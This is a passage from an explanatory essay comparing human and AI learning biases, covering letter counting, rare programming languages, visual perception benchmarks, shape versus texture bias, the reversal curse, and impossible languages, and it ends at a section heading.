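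The largest recent gap is in programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five very rare languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the rare languages, even with a description of the language in the prompt and several attempts. The designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and a human programmer would also find it far harder than Python.

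In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six models edit files and run programs while working in four of these languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. The strongest models wrote Python programs that generated the code in the rare language. As in the base-7 example, they succeeded by translating between an unfamiliar system and one they knew well.

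### Why "strawberry" was hard to count

For a long time, many language models answered two instead of three when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". This looks like another simple rule that models apply unevenly, but the way models receive words could also explain the error.

*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives a typical split of "strawberry" into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives these as three entries from its vocabulary, which might be numbers 41, 507 and 9,213, and not as letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that to count the r's, the model must have learned which letters each token contains. In this example, it must have learned that entry 507 contains one r and entry 9,213 contains two. A person who saw only the three numbers would have the same difficulty, however well they could count.

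If the errors occur because tokens hide letters, text with shorter tokens should be easier, whereas if unfamiliarity is the cause, ordinary words should be easier than nonsense. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested these explanations by giving eight models English words and random strings of the same length. The random strings averaged 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for the English words. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did, which favours the hidden-letter explanation over unfamiliarity.

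Hidden letters are only part of the explanation. When Larni and colleagues asked how many letters a word had, models that answered without reasoning were right 97.7% of the time for single-token words, even though all the letters in such words are hidden. They were right only 46.2% of the time for words of six or more tokens. Models have apparently learned the lengths of common tokens but have more trouble combining several of them. Longer words also have more letters to count, which probably accounts for some of the drop. McCoy and colleagues also found in spelling tests that models could reliably spell their tokens.

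Some errors remain even when the letters are visible. *State Stream Transformer* describes a model that correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y but counted two r's. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy at counting a letter depended more on how many times it appeared than on how the word split into tokens. Tokens explain why letter counting is harder for models than for people, but some of the errors come from counting itself.

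An experimenter could separate these causes by varying the tokens and the familiarity of the word separately. The model would count the letters in "strawberry" and in an invented word, each written first normally and then with spaces between the letters, so that every letter became its own token. If spacing removed the errors for both words, the cause would be the input. If the model still did worse on the invented word with spaces, the cause would more likely be how it generalized.

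The cipher experiments already control for much of the effect of tokenization. The low-probability sentences were shuffled versions of the medium-probability ones, so they contained the same words and nearly the same tokens. Tokenization also hides letters just as much with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 could decode only the shift of 3.

A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" is no longer strong evidence that a model can count letters, because developers may have trained their models on that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found signs that they had. Leading models answered the original question correctly in November 2025, but Gemini answered incorrectly when another r and a distracting parenthesis were added. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occurred.

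Reasoning usually helps with tasks like these. But in the tests by Larni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, with 95.2% accuracy when it answered directly and 88.6% when it reasoned first.

### Whether people show the same effect

People also do better on familiar material, and they judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. McCoy and colleagues note that people read likely sentences more easily than unlikely ones and sometimes perform a practised task better than a similar new one. They say they can't make strong claims about how people and models differ without testing people on the same tasks, but they suspect that these effects are weaker in people, who can deliberately follow an abstract procedure. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that people might do worse under changed rules if they had to hurry, but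 not if they had enough time.

Experiments with letter puzzles compare people and models directly. If "a b" changes to "a c", then "g h" should change to "g i". Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, and finally an invented one made of symbols such as * and @. The whole alphabet was shown each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

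| Player | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scored well above the children on the familiar alphabet but below them on the symbols. Not knowing the symbols' order doesn't fully explain the drop, because Claude 3.5 could name the symbols before and after a given one about as well as it could with letters, yet its score on the puzzles still fell by 22 points. The comparison favours people in one respect, because the models had to answer in at most ten tokens and so could not write out any steps.

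Lewis and Mitchell (2024) had also tested older GPT models and people on shuffled alphabets, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models' accuracy fell sharply while people's stayed high, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). That paper also describes a 2025 reply, which tested models on shuffled alphabets again and concluded that models' analogical reasoning can extend beyond familiar forms.

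The kinds of error also differ. A hurried person could easily misread "chanted" as "changed", since people also use context to fill in words they are unsure of. Decoding a message about a professor as a line from *Hamlet* is a much less human mistake. A person who could not decode the message would more likely leave a gap or give up.

Reasoning models have become more like people in one way, because they may now take extra steps on an unfamiliar task instead of getting it wrong. But they don't necessarily slow down on the same problems as people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had people and models judge how likely various conclusions were, and found that the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and people's response times was only 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.18 for Gemini 3.

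## Simple pictures that models misread

Many language models also accept pictures, and some of their most basic mistakes are about what a picture shows. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, 316 of them with a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model sorted the errors by cause, so these shares are approximate, but a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

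On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues counted a family as passed only if a model answered each variant correctly four times. The top five averaged 86% on this measure.

The measure penalizes even one mistake heavily. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs picked at random would all be right. If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 runs right, its score for the whole family drops from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways of picking four runs of the variant with the wrong answer avoid the mistake.

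### Questions chosen because models failed them

The researchers started from model mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least one model from a slightly larger group also had to get each variant wrong. Four people then tried the original question in each family, and the researchers kept the family if at least three of them answered correctly. A check for ambiguous pictures and faulty answer keys removed another 115 families and left 136.

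Because of this selection, the scores don't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures, but they are better evidence of where the remaining weaknesses lie. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and different models still tended to fail on the same ones. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three variants together, and random errors would be spread more evenly.

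The 73% figure also depends on the mix of questions. Of all the questions, 58% included pictures, so a picture question led, on average, to about twice as many wrong answers or more compared with a text question.

Although the questions are described as easy for people, the benchmark doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people were across variants of a question. If their mistakes on four variants were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all four right only 68% of the time.

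The results suggest that people and models fail on different types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The people and the models did not answer exactly the same questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. Some of the human errors also resembled those of chatbots. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. In 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model likewise accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle that the researchers had changed.

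### Steaming mugs and neon letters

One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The correct answer is four. A person would probably check each mug in turn to see whether it is at the front and has steam above it. In 173 of the models' 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A rough estimate would produce errors like these, but so would careful counting that skipped a mug.

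Another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). A person reads a word, counts to the third letter and looks at its colour. A model that has turned the sign into text may have the same trouble finding the third letter as models had counting the r's in "strawberry", and it still has to match that letter to a place in the picture. Asking for the third letters without their colours, and then for the colours of the first letters, would show which step fails.

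Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because they solved nearly every family at least once. But one right answer in 16 attempts at four different questions counts as solving a family, which is a generous test. Roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also points to missing abilities. It has 2,876 picture questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them correctly within three tries. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models had to judge whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. There was room in the gaps, but all three said no on all three attempts.

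### Shape against texture

The best-studied difference between human and machine vision comes from image classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a network trained on photographs can learn to rely on either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They then measured shape bias:

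shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 96%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had one of 22%, and labelled the cat an Indian elephant.

The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the network had learned much of its preference for texture from ordinary photographs. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the texture bias of convolutional networks comes from their architecture and that more data will not fix it. The retraining result is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the retrained network was using less than the whole shape.

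An earlier experiment makes this plausible. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, and a convolutional network named only five by their shape. They also scrambled the parts of silhouettes that networks had recognized. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers made small changes along the edges instead, the networks failed and people still recognized the objects. A network can therefore get a "shape" answer right from pieces of outline, such as a pointed ear, without using the overall shape.

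Larger models narrowed the gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87%. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and over a thousand models on objects whose outlines were broken into fragments. Most models performed near chance, but those trained on around five billion examples began to approach human accuracy. People recognize objects more easily when the fragments show which way the outline runs, and the same bias appeared in models as their training sets grew. This is good evidence that a network can acquire a human-like bias from enough data.

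Recognizing an object from shape alone is harder than choosing shape over texture. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports a study in the journal *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. They compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the details but destroyed the usual outline. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none matched the human pattern across all the conditions.

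Südostschweiz attributes the result to networks' reliance on local detail. Unfamiliarity with silhouettes may also contribute, since photographs probably far outnumber them in most training sets. The networks differed in both design and training, so a quirk of one architecture can't explain the result.

A smaller 2026 study, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, found a similar gap using pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues. When the pictures had no shading to show depth, five leading networks classified 35% of objects by shape and 27% by texture. People told to go by shape were right 87% of the time. The networks received no such instruction, but their shape and texture answers together came to only about 61%.

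### Patterns that people barely notice

An adversarial image is a picture with tiny changes calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. To a person it usually looks the same as the original. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes exploit patterns that do help predict what a picture shows.

Suppose a network has to tell cats (y = +1) from dogs (y = −1), and it computes a number f(x) that measures some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after someone makes the worst possible small change to each picture. For a faint pattern in the pixels, f(x) might average +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, while an invisible change can shift it by 0.3 in either direction. The average of y × f(x) is then 0.1 on the original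 pictures and −0.2 after the worst change. Training a network only for accuracy rewards using this pattern, because it helps classify the original pictures.

To test the idea, the researchers took a standard set of small pictures in ten categories and altered each one very slightly so that an existing network would put it in the next category on the list. They then changed its label to match. Pictures of cats, for instance, were labelled "deer", although they still looked like cats. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance. If it had learned from the visible animals, it would have called the test cats "deer". It must instead have learned patterns in the tiny changes that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

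In this experiment's terms, the visible animal and the faint pattern both fit ordinary training photographs, but people's biases favour the animal much more strongly than the network's do. This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial image. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

Altered images can influence people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same picture. In one pair, both copies showed a vase, but one had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. When asked which looked more like a cat, people chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale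 from 0 to 255. The effect was small, and nobody would mistake the vase for a cat, but it suggests that people pick up some of the same patterns as networks and give them far less weight.

### The encoder and the language model

In a common design, a network called an image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the text. A wrong answer can come from either the encoder or the language model.

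Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found evidence that the encoder is a source of the errors. They collected pairs of pictures that looked clearly different to people but that CLIP, a popular encoder, represented almost identically. Multimodal models, which take both text and pictures, did badly on simple questions about the differences. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and captions seldom mention details such as which way a dog is facing. The training data and training task explain the error here better than the network's design does.

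In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, in which the language model failed to use information that the encoder had supplied. They tested open models on tasks such as judging depth, and compared the answers with simple readouts from the models' own encoders. The readouts did much better, while the full models were often close to chance.

Encoders also differ widely. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of pictures made from the same local pieces, arranged to show different objects. Transformers trained to match pictures with text, a type many multimodal models use as encoders, were among the best. Poor processing of overall shape is therefore not a general explanation for the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. The benchmark also did not test the encoders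 separately.

### Why reasoning helps less with pictures

When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Extra reasoning added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects across all 18 models.

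Written steps help with parity or long addition because each step gives the model a reliable result to use in the next. With a picture, the model can use the encoder's numbers again, but it can't get more detail from the image. If the encoder has merged two overlapping keys into one, a longer chain of reasoning will still start from one key. Of the failures, 16% involved partly hidden or overlapping objects.

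A person can look at a picture again, one object at a time. The models in this test received the whole picture and had no tools for cropping or enlarging it, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that restriction. The gap is much wider on tasks that depend on repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on such tasks, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6% at its highest reasoning setting.

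But lost detail can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped some models with pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 35.9% at low effort to 55.7% at its highest setting. The encoder must have supplied much of the information the model needed for those extra correct answers, but the model didn't use it reliably at low effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, though some of that drop may be chance because there were only 51 families of vision questions.

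## Learning a ranking from separate comparisons

Short written sentences allow a closer comparison between people and models than pictures do, because both can get the same words, while a model's encoder may lose some of a picture's detail. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) gave people and language models the same true-or-false lessons about who is better at chess, then tested what else each could work out.

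### Five chess players

The players were Lincoln, Roosevelt, Kennedy, Einstein and Presley, ranked by invented ability. The three presidents always took first, third and fifth place. In the "aligned" condition Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect, and in the "unaligned" condition Presley ranked above Einstein.

Suppose the order, from best to worst, is Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. The lessons compared only neighbours, and each pair's names always came in the same order. A learner might see "Roosevelt is better than Einstein" (false) and "Roosevelt is worse than Einstein" (true), but never a lesson that named Einstein before Roosevelt. The four pairs of neighbours gave eight lessons, which people went through 20 times with immediate feedback. The test had 40 questions, covering all ten pairs in both orders and with both "better" and "worse".

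Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who got at least 80% of the lessons right in the last four rounds. These 54 averaged 90% on the test in the aligned condition and 86% in the unaligned one. The researchers also fine-tuned three open-weight models from 2024: DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models learned every lesson perfectly but averaged only 79% on the test in the aligned condition and 73% in the unaligned one.

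| Type of question | Example | Questions | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | Roosevelt is worse than Einstein | 8 | Almost all correct |
| Reversed lesson | Einstein is better than Roosevelt | 8 | No better than guessing |
| One player between | Lincoln is better than Roosevelt | 12 | Intermediate |
| Two players between | Einstein is better than Kennedy | 8 | Intermediate |
| Three players between | Lincoln is better than Kennedy | 4 | Higher |

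A learner that remembered the eight lessons and guessed everything else would score 60%, so the models had learned more than the lessons. If they got all the lessons and half of the reversed lessons right, they must have answered about 81% of the multi-step questions correctly in the aligned condition and 71% in the unaligned one to reach their overall scores. Han and McClelland suggest that the players at the two ends of the ranking are easier to learn. In this example, those are Lincoln, who wins every comparison, and Kennedy, who loses every one. But a model that had learned the whole ranking would also have answered the reversed lessons correctly.

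### One list or separate facts

When asked after the test, 29 of the 54 people said they had relied on a ranking during the lessons, and 37 said they had relied on one during the test. The others seem to have remembered the lessons separately and combined them when a question required it. People who used a ranking scored about ten points higher and were faster on most multi-step questions.

The example shows why a list helps. Someone who has numbered the players from 1 to 5 can answer "Is Kennedy better than Einstein?" by comparing 5 with 2. Someone who remembers separate lessons has to find three of them:

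- Kennedy is worse than Presley.
- Roosevelt is better than Presley.
- Roosevelt is worse than Einstein.

They then have to reverse the second lesson, so that Presley is worse than Roosevelt, and combine all three. If they recall each lesson correctly 95% of the time, they will recall all three correctly only 86% of the time. The list also makes reversed questions easy, because Einstein is second and Roosevelt third whichever name the question mentions first.

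The eight lessons fit both ways of storing them, and nobody told people to build a list. Their tendency to build one is therefore an inductive bias, though not everybody showed it. The evidence that the list helps is partly circumstantial, because people chose their own strategies and described them afterwards. Better learners may be more likely to build a list in the first place.

The same models did better when the researchers put the lessons in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, but they still scored below people. They also relied more on prior expectations. When one or two players ranked between the pair being compared, the models' accuracy clearly depended on whether Einstein outranked Presley, even when they wrote out their reasoning first.

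Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking as a single line. It answered every question correctly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for each. When they gave it only the lessons relevant to each question, it was about as accurate as people but wrote more reasoning for longer chains. The model could use an ordered list but had not made one itself, much as GPT-4o could use a list of number properties in the number game.

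The evidence that people resist prior expectations better than models do is weaker for fine-tuned models. The difference between the aligned and unaligned conditions was 4.6 points for people and 5.8 for the fine-tuned models. It was statistically significant only for the models, but with 54 people the experiment could easily have missed a real effect among them.

### Facts stored in one direction

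The models' trouble with reversed lessons resembles an earlier finding in *The Reversal Curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

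GPT-4 showed a similar gap on facts about real people from its original training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training text.

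Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how training changes the weights. When the model learns to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is", it may store information about Hawthorne with its representation of the music. The weight update depends only on that prediction, so it may not also store information about the music with Hawthorne's name, even though that would be sensible.

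In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. Its weights work like a table with a row for each name in a question and a column for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry in Alice's row and Bob's column. The reverse question uses the entry in Bob's row and Alice's column, which gradient descent leaves no higher than the entries for the other wives in that row. This is an inductive bias of the training method, since a table with both entries raised would fit the training data just as well.

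The chess task differs in that each question contains both names and the model only has to answer "true" or "false". The models still failed, so the difficulty can't come only from having to produce a missing name. Their training may have tied each answer to the exact wording of a lesson.

A learner also shouldn't reverse every sentence by swapping its names, since that would turn "Einstein is better than Kennedy" into "Kennedy is better than Einstein". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that a fair test has to use the correct inverse relation, which in this example is "worse than".

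People have a milder form of the problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite experiments in which people found backward recall harder, but they know of no case in which people fail as completely as the fine-tuned models did.

### The same facts in a prompt

Despite the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues found that language models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning more systematically, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model got almost none of the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities right after fine-tuning, but nearly all of them right when the whole training set was in the prompt instead.

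Both conditions in this experiment used the same facts and original model, so neither the facts nor the model explains the difference. The model generalized differently depending on whether it learned the facts through weight updates or from its prompt. A language model therefore doesn't have a single inductive bias for learning facts.

In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the comparisons used made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The gap was also smaller on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge, and fine-tuning did better than chance there. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer "eagles are a type of bird".

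Lampinen and colleagues also used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training facts, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities, and sometimes better on other tests. This is a little like a person working out the consequences of a lesson while studying, except that the researchers decided when the model did it.

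### Removing the reversal curse

An early remedy was to train models on text in both its original and reversed order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept names intact when reversing the text. This training greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

Ma and colleagues found a remedy that doesn't require stating the reversed facts. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 100 invented couples, with added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%. It was close to 100% with single-token names, but only 10% with three-token names. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not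 help, although it contains just as little information about who is married to whom.

Another approach hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities to 86% for BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. A version of the training for the newer Gemma 3 reached 45%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

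They also looked for signs that the models now stored each fact once, in a form usable in either direction, but found few. The forward and reversed versions had very different representations, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The classifier may have missed a more complicated connection, but the evidence suggests that the models had learned two separate facts, while a person with an ordered list needs only one.

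Reasoning helps less with pure reversals than with combining facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its own knowledge before answering. When the answer required joining two facts it had learned separately, the model did about as well as when all the facts were in the prompt. On pure reversals, it could only suggest possible names and check each one in the forward direction. It did better than chance, but the checks were unreliable and it did much worse than with the facts in the prompt. People sometimes do the same, running through likely singers when they can't remember who sang a song.

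### Where models do form an order

Other experiments show that training can produce something like a ranking. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on neighbouring pairs from a fixed order of seven images. The transformers also judged pairs that were not neighbours better than chance, and did best when the two images were far apart in the order. Cheng and Lippl (2026) found in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that pretrained language models fine-tuned on ordered pairs could infer comparisons they had not seen.

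Both studies presented training pairs in both orders. But Han and McClelland presented each pair in only one order and chose the lessons so that every multi-step question required at least one reversal. This suggests that their models mainly had difficulty with reversing comparisons rather than with ranking itself.

Learning from a prompt isn't always better, either. When Geerts and colleagues trained transformers to answer from neighbouring pairs in the prompt, and asked only about those pairs in training, the transformers learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer rather than infer the rest of the order. Six of the seven full-sized language models, when they had to answer only yes or no, did better if the prompt suggested imagining the items on a number line than if it suggested a circle.

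The strongest evidence of similarity comes from *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which distinguished the two strategies by how accuracy changes with the distance between items in the ranking. Learners who remember the ranking as a list find distant items easier to tell apart than neighbours, while those who join comparisons one at a time find distant items harder because they need more steps.

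Forty people did better on items far apart in the ranking when they had practised the order, but worse on such items when the items were new and the comparisons were on the screen. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same contrast between facts from pretraining, such as countries' populations, and new comparisons in the prompt. In one model, Qwen3-32B, erasing the part of its activations that tracked rank damaged its answers from memory but not its reasoned answers. Switching off 32 attention heads that attend to the prompt damaged the reasoned answers instead.

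People in this study also relied on prior expectations. Given statements that ranked nine animals by weight, they made more mistakes when the order was shuffled than when it matched reality. Language models usually did worse when the order in the prompt contradicted what they knew, but more reasoning generally helped.

These results fit the chess experiment if the amount and variety of training matter. A model's training text mentions countries' populations many times and in many wordings. Han and McClelland's models had only eight sentences about chess, and people built a ranking from the same eight.

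### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection to comparing people with models on the chess task is that people could think between lessons, whereas fine-tuning only adjusted the models' weights towards the right answer, "true" or "false". People had also practised putting things in order all their lives, but this is a weaker objection because the models had read a vast number of rankings in pretraining.

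Details of the fine-tuning may also matter. Han and McClelland used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they tried only a few settings. The models went through the lessons 75 times and needed about 35 rounds to exceed 90% accuracy, while people needed about ten. People also learn language from far less text. The human scores describe only successful learners, because the study dropped the 18 people who had not learned the lessons. This was reasonable for a test of generalization, but it favoured the human side.

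Fine-tuning may also be the wrong thing to compare with human learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) starts from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze, ignoring the food and water. When the rats later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. Lampinen and colleagues argue that learning through weights mostly keeps what the current task needs, whereas animals can also recall particular experiences and use them for a new purpose. In their experiments, a model generalized better on many such problems when a retrieval system added the relevant training examples to its prompt. They gave this system perfect knowledge of which examples were relevant, so the results show what such a memory could contribute but not how a model would find the right memories.

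By this argument, a person resembles a model with both trained weights and a searchable store of past lessons. But the models with every chess lesson in their prompts still did worse than people, so perfect memory of the lessons was not enough to match them. For a closer comparison, researchers could have a current model take notes between lessons and then answer from those notes alone. The notes would show whether the model built a ranking or just copied the eight sentences.

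## Possible and impossible languages

The people in the chess experiment learned more from eight sentences than the models did. Children face a similar problem on a much larger scale when they learn their first language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) notes that infinitely many grammars fit the sentences a child hears, yet children reliably arrive at the same one within a few years. The linguist Noam Chomsky explains this with a "universal grammar", a set of inborn constraints, specific to language, that limit the kinds of grammar a child considers. These constraints would be a very strong inductive bias.

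### Rules that children do not consider

Someone who has heard "The dog will bark" and "Will the dog bark?" could conclude that English forms questions by moving either the third word or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog in the corner will bark", the first rule gives "In the dog the corner will bark?" and the second gives the correct "Will the dog in the corner bark?" Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains that rules of the second type, which depend on how words group into phrases, are everywhere in natural languages, whereas rules that work purely by counting words are unheard of.

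An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the ordinary way. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". A learner like that would be a poor model of a child and could not help explain why known languages avoid rules that depend on counting. It would probably also learn more slowly, because it would need examples to rule out many grammars that a child never considers.

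The absence of such languages is only indirect evidence about children, since history and the needs of communication also shape languages. A direct test would mean raising children on an impossible language, which *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) calls deeply unethical, so researchers have tested adults instead. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes a 1993 study of a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the rules of an invented language that ignored sentence structure.

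### English with the words rearranged

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested Chomsky's claim in *Mission* by altering English text using rules that no human language is known to follow. The table applies their main rules to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". For simplicity, it moves whole words, whereas most of the paper's rules move tokens.

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
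| Full reversal | Insert a marker R at random, then reverse everything | bookshelf messy very R his cleans He |
| Partial reversal | Insert R at random, then reverse what follows it | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Local shuffle | Reorder each group of three in the same way | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even-odd shuffle | Take every other word, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
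| Fixed shuffle | Use one arbitrary order for each sentence length | messy He bookshelf his very cleans |
| Random shuffle | Use a new random order for each sentence | very his He messy bookshelf cleans |
| Word hop | Replace the verb's ending with a marker four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

In the last language, S marks a singular verb and P marks a plural one. The marker goes wherever the count ends, even in the middle of a phrase, as in "He clean it with a big S red broom".

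### What GPT-2 learned

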